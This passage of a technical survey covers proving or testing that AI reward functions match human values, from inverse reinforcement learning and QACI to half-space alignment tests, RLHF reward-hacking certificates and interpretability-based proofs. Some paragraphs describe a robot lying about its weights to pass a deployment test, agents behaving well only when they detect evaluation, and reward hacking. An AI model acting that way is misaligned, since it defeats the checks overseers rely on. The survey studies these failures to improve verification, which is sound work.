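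"Always be able to return to the start" is a requirement about what the robot can do, so the robot can satisfy it without ever returning. An engineer can turn it into a reward for one known warehouse by listing every state from which the robot can get back, but the list may be wrong for another warehouse. The safety specifications of Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this limitation because they take both the world model and the policy as inputs.

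### From behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from what the person does. Ng and Russell, who introduced the method in 2000, already knew that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, suppose a worker who carries parcels always takes the corridor. Here are two explanations:

| Reward function | Corridor | Shortcut, 5% collision risk | Shortcut, no forklifts |
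|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for delivery, −1 per move, −100 for collision | 7.89 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 1 for entering the corridor, 0 for anything else | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both reward functions make the corridor the best choice while forklifts cross the lane. Once the forklifts had gone, the shortcut would be the best choice under the first, but an AI that had learned the second would keep using the corridor. Watching the worker on a day without forklifts would show which explanation is right. In general, observing perfectly rational people in enough different environments resolves this kind of ambiguity, leaving only harmless differences such as whether every reward is doubled.

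*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which represents all of a person's reasoning, including biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). An opposite planner, −*p*, treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so it produces the same policy when given −*R*. The worker may want safe deliveries and be good at getting them, or may want collisions and consistently fail to cause them. More observation cannot settle which is true, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

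Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. The reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs. A reward of zero everywhere, paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour, is probably simpler than any realistic account of human psychology. A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. If an AI knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it chooses, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

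Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how people plan. A common one is that people choose better options more often and make random errors. This rules out the explanation that the worker wants collisions. But real errors are often systematic, such as forgetting or putting too much weight on the present, and an AI that assumes errors are random could mistake a habitual error for a preference. Any proof that a learned reward function is correct would need a premise about human planning that behaviour alone cannot confirm. Many methods also assume that the person's preferences fit a Markov reward function, but Skalse and Abate's results show that this is often false.

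### Through a person's reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good, in place of a list of good things. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a precise goal. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of one human brain.
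2. Specify a simulated environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Define *U* as the utility function that this person finally chooses.

The hope is that an AI could estimate *U* well enough to act on it without anyone running the simulation. The essay compares *U* to the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which is easy to define and infeasible to count. Mathematicians have a theorem that approximates the number of primes with a tiny relative error, but there is no comparable theorem about what someone would believe after centuries of thought.

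The procedure also leaves open whose brain to model, from what age, in what surroundings and for how long. The essay's main objection is that each choice could change *U*, so ethical decisions would be hidden in technical settings. Leaving hunger out of the model, for instance, might make the modeled person think more clearly but sympathize less with the hungry. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but knew of no earlier goal that was precise and would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

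QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", avoids the brain model by referring to files on real computers. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define it roughly as follows:

1. Consider every universe that a quantum computer program could generate, and give each a weight.
2. In each universe, look for certain files that the developers have saved, including a question file and two large files of data that help to identify our world. To find a file, the formula considers pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the universe into the file and everything else, and the other puts them back together. Simple, fast pairs count for more.
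3. Use the second program to replace the question file with a different question, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
4. Search the future of this altered world for an answer file that carries a signature computed from the question and the answer. The idea is that a person there has read the new question, thought about it and saved a signed reply.
5. Interpret the answer as a mathematical formula that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score from 0 to 1. This formula can use the same device to ask further questions.
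6. Combine the scores from all the universes and file locations into one function, *Score*: *A* → [0, 1], where *A* is the finite set of actions.

The AI then takes one action, the one it expects to score highest. *Score* ranks actions instead of outcomes, so it is not strictly a utility function. Leake and Persson saw no clear benefit in a version that ranks outcomes. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano leaves open whether scoring actions is a satisfactory substitute.

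Several parts of QACI are placeholders. Leake and Persson list requirements for the signature function but do not construct one. They assume an interpreter that turns text into mathematics, and they mark the rule for combining scores as a "maybe", with averaging and a form of bargaining as candidates. The AI is only a symbol for a program that finds high-scoring actions. The formula contains no definition of a person. Any correctly signed file would count as the answer, whoever or whatever produced it, so the formula depends on the right person being at the computer. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, says that the program for extracting a file would return "garbage" in most other worlds, and relies on the successful cases to outweigh the noise.

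Even with these gaps filled, nobody could calculate *Score* directly. It involves infinitely many universes and all programs of a certain type that halt on every input, and no algorithm can decide which programs do. A verifier might still prove some facts about *Score*, but proving that one realistic action scores higher than another would require predicting what the person would answer. QACI comes close to a utility function that people can write down, but its definition makes it practically impossible to check whether an agent follows it.

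### When the agent adopts a better model

A utility function that refers to the states of one model can become undefined when the agent replaces that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines which states the agent should prefer.

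An agent whose model changes can translate its utility function to the new model. If *U* gives a utility to each state of the old model, and a map *φ* turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones, the agent can use the expected value of *U* under *φ*. De Blanc chooses *φ*, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible. Utility could instead be defined over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc rejects this because people care about the room and not the thermometer reading, which the agent could manipulate.

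In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map found in ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as expected.

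This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same map would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and it is unclear whether the programmers would agree with those values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and becomes infeasible for large ones.

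Other replies are meant to make the goal less dependent on a particular model. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses how an AI could extend a concept sensibly to new circumstances, as physicists did with "mass" when they adopted special relativity. QACI's formula refers to files in any universe a quantum computer could generate, so the definition stays the same when the agent's own model changes, though the agent still has to work out what it implies in the new model.

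Engineers can also avoid most of the problem by writing a limited safety specification instead of a full utility function. For example, the specification "keep a minimum distance from every object" refers to positions in the verifier's world model, which engineers can hold fixed while the agent's own model changes. If a gate checks each action against this fixed model, nobody has to translate the agent's concepts. If engineers replace the verifier's model, they have to re-express only a few terms, such as "distance" and "object". Such a specification also doesn't have to rank populations or be inferred from behaviour, and it can stay separate from the reward function, so nobody has to find the right collision penalty.

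The drawback, as with the crushed parcel and the blocked fire exit, is that the specification does not constrain anything else. The robot still needs an objective to choose among the permitted actions. With a badly learned reward function, it could keep its distance from every worker and still deliver all the parcels to the wrong station.

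## Testing whether an agent's reward function matches a human's

Checking a robot's learned reward function is a narrower problem than writing a utility function, because the owner only needs to know whether the rewards lead to acceptable choices, not their exact values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short set of questions, like a driving test, that a person could ask any robot.

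### The half-space test

Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected discounted total that any policy can reach from state *s* under the human's reward function, and let *V*^π(*s*) be what the robot's policy *π* reaches under the same reward function. The robot is *ε*-aligned if

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ≤ *ε* for every state *s*.

Exact alignment means *ε* = 0. The condition must hold in every state, so good deliveries elsewhere cannot make up for a bad choice at the forklift lane.

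To test this with few questions, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that maximise its expected total reward under some reward function of its own. They also assume that the robot's and the human's reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features.

Suppose the features are the numbers of urgent and ordinary parcels delivered, and the owner's weights are (2, 1). At one dock, the robot can deliver one urgent parcel, with features (1, 0), or one ordinary parcel, (0, 1). At another, it can deliver three ordinary parcels, (0, 3), or one urgent one, (1, 0). The owner prefers the urgent parcel at the first dock (2 against 1) and the ordinary parcels at the second (3 against 2). A robot with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) makes the same choices if *w*₁ > *w*₂ and 3*w*₂ > *w*₁, or

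*w*₂ < *w*₁ < 3*w*₂.

A robot with weights (5, 2) passes, because 2 < 5 < 6. One with weights (5, 1) fails, because 5 is more than 3. It would deliver the urgent parcel at the second dock and leave the owner worse off by 1, so it is *ε*-aligned for *ε* = 1 but not exactly aligned.

Each inequality allows the weights on one side of a line, or of a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more features. The allowed side is called a half-space, and the robot passes if its weights lie in all the half-spaces.

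For tasks with many steps, the tester replaces the features with expected discounted totals. Let Φ(*s*, *a*) be the feature totals if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the owner's best policy. For every state, every action *a* that is best for the owner and every other action *b*, the robot's weights *w*′ must satisfy

*w*′ · Φ(*s*, *a*) > *w*′ · Φ(*s*, *b*).

A finite environment has finitely many such inequalities, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones. If they all hold, no single departure from the owner's best policy is an improvement under the robot's reward function. A standard theorem then implies that this policy is optimal for the robot too. Because every departure is strictly worse, a rational robot will take only actions that the owner considers best, and the tester can establish this without working out the robot's policy.

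The inequalities must be strict. A robot with weights (1, 1) is indifferent at the first dock and might deliver either parcel, and a robot with weights (0, 0) might do anything.

Passing the test proves that a robot is aligned, but an aligned robot can also fail if the owner is indifferent between two actions. Suppose a third dock offers three urgent parcels, six ordinary ones, or two urgent and one ordinary. These are worth 6, 6 and 5 to the owner, so the test requires the robot to value each of the first two options above the third. The robot with weights (5, 2) values them at 15, 12 and 12. It would deliver the three urgent parcels, which is one of the owner's two best options, but it fails the test because it values the six ordinary parcels no more than the third option.

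### What the tester can ask

The number of questions depends on what the robot can answer. In the table, *k* is the number of features and *d* is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

| The tester asks for | Questions needed | With 10 features and *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in single states | At most *k* | 10 |
| Its expected totals for states and actions | At most *k*(*d* + 1) | 50 |
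| Its preference between two courses of action | Few, since random questions narrow the allowed weights exponentially fast | Depends on the task |
| The action it would take in a state | No finite number gives certainty | – |

The tester can use rewards and expected totals to solve for the weights and then check the inequalities, whereas a preference gives an inequality directly. The questions "One urgent parcel or one ordinary?" and "Three ordinary parcels or one urgent?" are a complete test for the first two docks.

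Actions are weaker evidence because a robot that chooses at random can pick the right ones by luck. Brown and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the robot, no finite number of observed actions establishes exact alignment. A tester can still become confident in a small environment. If a robot tosses a coin at both docks, the chance that it picks the right action ten times at each is about one in a million. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. If the robot takes a bad action in some state once in a thousand times, the tester needs about 3,000 queries in that state for a 95% chance of seeing it.

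Querying every state is often impractical, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting a few. One picks "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average one. Another picks states along the routes that would teach a learner the most about the owner's reward. The last picks the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities.

### From grids to driving

In one experiment, a robot crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50, losing 1 for each ordinary cell and 50 for each water cell. Two preference questions are enough to prove any rational robot aligned: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and whether it prefers ordinary cells to water.

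Brown and colleagues tested 50 misaligned robots on larger sets of random grids. Asking for weights or preferences identified all of them, as the theorem predicts. Among the tests that used only questions about actions, the one based on teaching routes was the most accurate and only occasionally passed a misaligned robot. The one based on non-redundant inequalities used fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state test needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function did not become more complicated.

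These tests require the owner's reward function in explicit form, which people usually cannot supply. For a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues therefore let a program build the test from a person's preferences:

1. The program shows pairs of trajectories and asks which one the person prefers.
2. From the answers, it infers a probability distribution over the person's weights.
3. It discards questions where the two trajectories differ in estimated value by less than *ε*, since an *ε*-aligned car could reasonably answer them differently.
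4. It removes duplicate and redundant questions. A car passes if it agrees with the person on all the rest.

With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only six questions, selected from 100. Using more than 50 preferences brought little improvement. The experiment counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much larger set of questions of the same kind, so the result shows that a short test can replace a long one. It does not measure how much value a car that passes would lose on the road.

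Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot study with their own preferences, in which accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned reward functions. They labeled a reward function aligned if the best trajectory under it seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a sensible driver rarely reaches, so the 72% is weak evidence for or against the test.

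*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how a robot can use a person's demonstrations to estimate whether its own policy is probably close to the best one under the person's unseen reward function. If not, the robot needs more demonstrations.

### Two artificial worlds

A half-space test applies to one environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that testing in two specially built environments can establish *ε*-alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ.

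The test uses two environments, with the human's rewards scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In every other state, the robot can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability *α* and otherwise to the worst. For a state with reward 0.6, a robot that shares the human's values stays if *α* is below 0.6 and gambles if it is above. In the first environment, *α* is slightly below the human's reward for each state, and in the second it is slightly above. A robot that always stays in the first and always gambles in the second must have nearly the same scaled rewards as the human.

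The permitted difference is *ε*(1 − *γ*)/2, where *γ* is the discount factor. For *ε* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9 this is 0.05, so the two gambles for the state above have *α* = 0.55 and *α* = 0.65. If *γ* rises to 0.99 with *ε* unchanged, the permitted difference shrinks to 0.005.

Brown and colleagues count this as two queries, but each query returns the robot's whole policy. With a million states, the two queries together return about two million actions. The proof also has to exclude a robot that values all states equally. Any behaviour is rational for such a robot, so it could pass by chance and then act badly elsewhere.

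### When the assumptions fail

The rationality assumption connects the robot's reward function to its behaviour. Consider a robot with weights (2.99, 1), which passes the test for the first two docks. At the second dock, three ordinary parcels are worth 3 to it and the urgent one 2.99. A planning error of 0.01, measured by its own reward function, can make it choose the urgent parcel, which is worth 1 less to the owner than the three ordinary ones. The half-space test puts no bound on such losses. The two-environment test does bound them, because a robot that passes it has rewards close to the human's. If the robot's policy falls short of its own optimum by at most *δ*, the human loses at most *ε* + *δ*. With either test, someone still has to establish *δ* for a trained network, and the network may not be maximising the reward function it reports at all.

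The guarantee no longer holds if the robot's reward function includes a feature that the human's lacks. Suppose the robot also gives a large weight to driving through the forklift lane. Neither of the first two docks involves the lane, so the robot answers both questions correctly and still takes the shortcut later. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be the outputs of a neural network, that robots can sometimes detect a missing feature and ask about it, and that an approximate match is still useful. These are reasonable arguments for using the test, but they don't restore the guarantee. A person also cannot easily say how much weight to give a network's unlabelled outputs, and some preferences, such as a cap on risk, cannot be written as a weighted sum of per-step features.

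The inequalities depend on the environment's dynamics, because the tester calculates the feature totals from those dynamics. Suppose half of the ordinary parcels from the second dock get lost. The three ordinary parcels are then worth 1.5 to the owner, who now prefers the urgent one. A robot with weights (1.2, 1) passes the original test, but even if it knows about the losses, it will still choose the ordinary parcels (1.5 against 1.2), and the owner loses 0.5. A new dock can cause the same kind of failure even when the model is correct. If the set of environments is known and finite, the tester can combine the inequalities from all of them.

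Honesty is the assumption most likely to fail for a capable agent, and it can conflict with rationality. A robot with weights (5, 1) can report (5, 2). If the robot must pass the test to be deployed, and deployment brings it more reward, then a rational robot that understands this has a reason to lie. Brown and colleagues assume the answers are true.

Observing the robot's behaviour instead of questioning it does not solve the problem if the robot can recognise a test. In that case, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, good behaviour in a finite evaluation is not enough to identify an aligned agent. Like Agarwal's argument, the theorem applies to evaluators who see only behaviour. It assumes that some possible agents behave well only under evaluation, and that the agent receives a signal correlated with being evaluated. It applies both to agents that deceive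 on purpose and to agents that are merely brittle in unfamiliar situations.

The theorem would not apply if an evaluator could inspect the agent's internals or make tests indistinguishable from normal use. The two-environment test would be hard to disguise as normal use, because a world where every state offers only staying put or taking a gamble looks nothing like a warehouse.

### Reward models for language models

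Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, learns an explicit reward function. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many reward models end in a linear layer, so the score is a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network.

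The half-space test is hard to apply here, although this looks like its setting. The features are unlabelled, nobody knows what weights a person would give them, and there are far too many possible texts to list the inequalities. The trained language model also only approximately maximises the score. Honesty is no obstacle, because engineers can read the weights.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a more limited property. Their training method samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more likely or less likely. The certificate is a radius, the distance that the final layer's weights can move before an answer's advantage changes sign:

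radius = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features).

The parcel example shows how this relates to the half-space test. The two options at each dock can be treated as two answers to a prompt, scored with weights (2, 1). At the second dock, the scores are 3 and 2, so the better option has an advantage of 0.5 over the average score. Its features, (0, 3), are about 1.58 from the average features, (0.5, 1.5). Dividing the advantage by this distance gives a radius of about 0.32, which equals the distance from (2, 1) to the line *w*₁ = 3*w*₂, where the choice flips. At the first dock, the radius is about 0.71.

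The theorem shows that a verdict is stable, but people may still disagree with it. If the owner's true weights were (4, 1), the reward model's choice at the second dock would be wrong, even though the certificate would still be valid. The formula also covers only changes to the final layer, while errors can arise anywhere in the network. In experiments where Ono and colleagues randomly perturbed the whole network, answers with a larger radius tended to keep their sign (a rank correlation of 0.72), but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

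The radius is still useful in training. The method gives less weight to answers with a small radius and can reverse the update for the most fragile ones. Ono and colleagues used larger models in place of human judges. The judge preferred a billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time, up from 21% with ordinary training. The method came first in five of six settings. The summaries still got worse when the usual penalty for drifting from the original model was very small.

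Other researchers infer an objective from a language model's outputs. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of models trained to avoid toxic text with those of the original models. From these pairs they computed a probability distribution over linear reward functions, for models of up to eight billion weights. Training an original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the real reward. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward picked out the trained model's answer in only about 73% of pairs.

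The distribution narrowed as more data came in, which Bou and colleagues present as progress in reducing the ambiguity of inferred rewards. This evidence is statistical and depends on fixed features and a linear reward. If the features omit something that the model's real reward depends on, the distribution can narrow around a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues could compare their results with the real reward, which an auditor of a deployed model would not have.

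A proof assistant can check whether preferences are coherent. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in Lean. According to the theorem, if preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. But the opposite preferences also satisfy the axioms, so a proof of coherence does not show whether a robot prefers safe deliveries or collisions.

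The remaining guarantees are statistical. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calculates a confidence interval for the difference in reward between two answers, and ranks one above the other only if the interval excludes zero. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests how well reward models hold up under realistic changes to their inputs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) bounds how often a language model judge agrees with people, and the bounds stay valid no matter when the auditor stops collecting human labels. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) presents a related method, but warns that its guarantees are not "absolute correctness certificates".

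As of late 2026, there appears to be no published proof that a reward model for a large language model agrees with human preferences on all answers. An agreement rate is an average over the answers the language model currently gives, and training changes those answers. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers fell towards 50%, or chance level, under ordinary training, but stayed at around 60% with their method.

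## Proofs built from an understanding of small transformers

General-purpose verifiers bound the output of each unit in a network without using information about the unit's role. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using this information. They worked out how a small transformer solves its task and proved a lower bound on its accuracy over all its possible inputs.

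The transformer reads *K* whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. For *K* = 4, Gross and colleagues trained 151 such transformers, each with a different random seed.

With four numbers, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run the transformer on every one. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For *K* = 20, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

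The shorter proofs have two parts. The first is a theorem that, given the weights of any transformer with this design, a certain program never returns a number above the transformer's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on particular weights. The record is far longer than the theorem, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of operations in the run.

### How the transformer finds the largest number

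The transformer's output is a score for each of the 64 possible answers. Gross and colleagues split the computation into three paths:

- The attention circuit decides how much weight each number in the sequence gets. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number, and hardly depends on the order of the sequence.
- The output circuit mostly copies. A number that gets all the attention raises its own score about 22 points above the other scores, on average.
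- The direct path passes the last number straight to the output. It contributes nothing useful, only disturbances of about 2.5 points.

In the sequence 7, 40, 39, 12, by these averages, 40 gets about 77% of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest, so 40 leads by about 12 points. The direct path is too weak to overturn that lead. In the sequence 39, 40, 39, 39, the three copies of 39 together get almost as much attention as 40 does. The lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, and the transformer may get the answer wrong.

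### A medium proof and a short one

The medium-length proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose that in the sequence 7, 40, 39, 12, the 39 pulls the answer away from 40 more than the 7 does. Replacing the 7 with a second 39 then makes the task harder, so if the transformer is right on the new sequence, it is also right on the original.

The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and for each one the program assumes the least favourable order. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The other 4.6 percentage points of the transformer's accuracy come from sequences that it gets right but the program cannot confirm. For example, if the transformer fails on 39, 40,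 39, 12, the program does not count 7, 40, 39, 12 as correct either.

The short proof avoids going through the 262,144 combinations by using more of what the team knows about the three paths:

1. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention. The program treats them as one group and assumes that the transformer attends to whichever of them does the most harm.
2. The direct path contributes little. The program finds its worst effect once and assumes that effect everywhere, instead of checking each pair of largest and last numbers.
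3. In some versions, the program replaces the 64-by-64 table of attention scores with a single pattern that rises with the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest one in the table. The program then adds a bound on everything the pattern leaves out.

The short proof takes about 2²¹ operations, but its average bound is only 70.2% because it adds worst cases that may never occur together. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number in the sequence. The parts are 0 and 10 for one value of that number, and 10 and 0 for another. The lead is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the bound falls to 34.9%.

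They wrote 102 versions of the proof: brute force, the medium proof and 100 variants of the short one. They also tried these on another 604 transformers with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. The table gives average results for the medium proof and the main version of the short one. For *K* above 4, they estimated the true accuracy from samples because brute force was infeasible.

| *K* | Vocabulary | True accuracy | Brute-force operations | Medium proof: operations | Medium proof: bound | Short proof: operations | Short proof: bound |
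|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 99.90% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 2²² | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 2²³ | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 2²⁴ | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

The medium proof scales well, running in under two minutes for sequences of 20 numbers. Its bound of 88.4% is still too weak for most safety purposes, since the transformer could still fail on more than one sequence in nine.

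### Why more understanding gave weaker bounds

The proofs that use the most knowledge about the transformer give the weakest guarantees. Gross and colleagues compare this to compressing a file. A short proof replaces the weights with a simpler description, and it has to use the worst case for every detail the description omits. They measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters it still takes from the weights. The count is about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the medium proof and 8,000 for the short one.

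Among proofs of similar length, the bound tends to be higher when the description is more accurate, that is, when the transformer's attention scores are closer to the single rising pattern. The team therefore proposes using proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should make a proof shorter without weakening it much. By this measure, their own explanation is incomplete. They could not shorten the part of the proof about the output circuit, apparently because they do not know how the circuit copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions.

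The hardest obstacle was what the team calls structureless noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, each consisting of a strong pattern, which the team understands, and a small residue that looks random. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the residues have little effect on the product. But a program that bounds the residues one matrix at a time has to assume that they could all reinforce one another. In one comparison, the exact error was about 1.8, while the matrix-by-matrix bound was about 97, which is too loose to give a useful bound on accuracy.

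For example, suppose a list of 32 numbers, each 1 or −1, is multiplied by a 32-by-32 matrix whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1. The results are typically about 0.57 in size because most of the terms cancel, but they could be as large as 3.2. After four such matrices, the typical size is 0.57⁴ ≈ 0.1 and the worst-case bound is 3.2⁴ ≈ 105.

Multiplying out the matrices would remove this problem, but it requires the computation that the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Deeper networks have nonlinear functions such as ReLU between the matrices, so the matrices can't just be multiplied together. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If so, many networks may behave well even though no short proof of this exists.

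### Modular addition, permutations and a small language model

The max-of-*K* transformers have no ReLU units, but most transformers have layers of ReLU or similar nonlinear units between their attention layers. Researchers had explained much of how networks do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. But they treated the ReLU layer as a black box or listed its output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that such a list is as long as the thing it describes, so it cannot shorten a proof. The paper instead explains that the layer approximates an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. With this explanation, a program can bound the network's error in linear time without trying every pair of inputs.

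Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in conflicting ways. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which the network treats all inputs symmetrically, and turned it into a proof:

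1. Build an idealised network that has this symmetry exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, the lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores depart from the idealised ones. Wherever the departure is too small to cancel the lead, the real network is right.

The program must return a valid bound even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the bound. The proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Using only the earlier explanations, the team could not prove a useful bound with less computation than brute force. This is good evidence that those explanations were incomplete, although a cleverer proof might have made better use of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as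 a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever its source.

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this for language models. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity, across many layers, as a combination of a few "features" that people can often interpret. The proposed proof follows the features from layer to layer:

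error after this layer ≤ *K* × (error after the previous layer) + (new error in this layer),

where *K* is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If *K* were 3 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 200 after nine layers.

One test of the method used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. The bounds are vacuous for the whole model but not within a single ReLU layer, where training can improve them. In an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserves about 10% of the layer's performance. Penalising the crosscoder for spreading the computation over many features raises this to about 60%. As with certified training, it is easier to prove something about a network trained to be simple. However, even when all the features are used, they recover only 13% of what the last layer contributes,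 compared with over 90% for the first layer.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has built its research programme around this idea. In the example with four random matrices, a typical-case estimate would be about 0.1, while a proof would have to allow for 105.

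The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues this work mainly because testing cannot measure the probability of very rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that labels an AI's output catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this from random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. Developers could then train the AI to lower the estimate, even if nobody had ever seen a catastrophic output.

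ARC does not expect people to understand the analysis. The explanation of a network could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an algorithm that, given a suitable explanation, estimates average behaviour at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it does not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, the algorithm may not conclude from this that the network usually outputs 1, but must base that conclusion on the weights.

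In 2025, ARC reported algorithms that match random testing on several problems with random structure, such as estimating how often a randomly generated logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ReLU networks with random weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, passes a statistical summary of all inputs through the network instead of individual inputs.

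The two-unit network for the absolute value, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), shows how the algorithm works. Suppose *x* follows a standard bell curve. Each unit's average output is then about 0.40, and adding the two gives the network's exact average, about 0.80. Each unit's variance is 0.34, so the total would be 0.68 if the units were independent. The true variance is only 0.36, because the units are never active together. To get the variance right, the algorithm also has to track the covariance between the units. In deeper networks, an error in the variance would distort the averages in later layers. More accurate versions track relationships among three or four units at a time.

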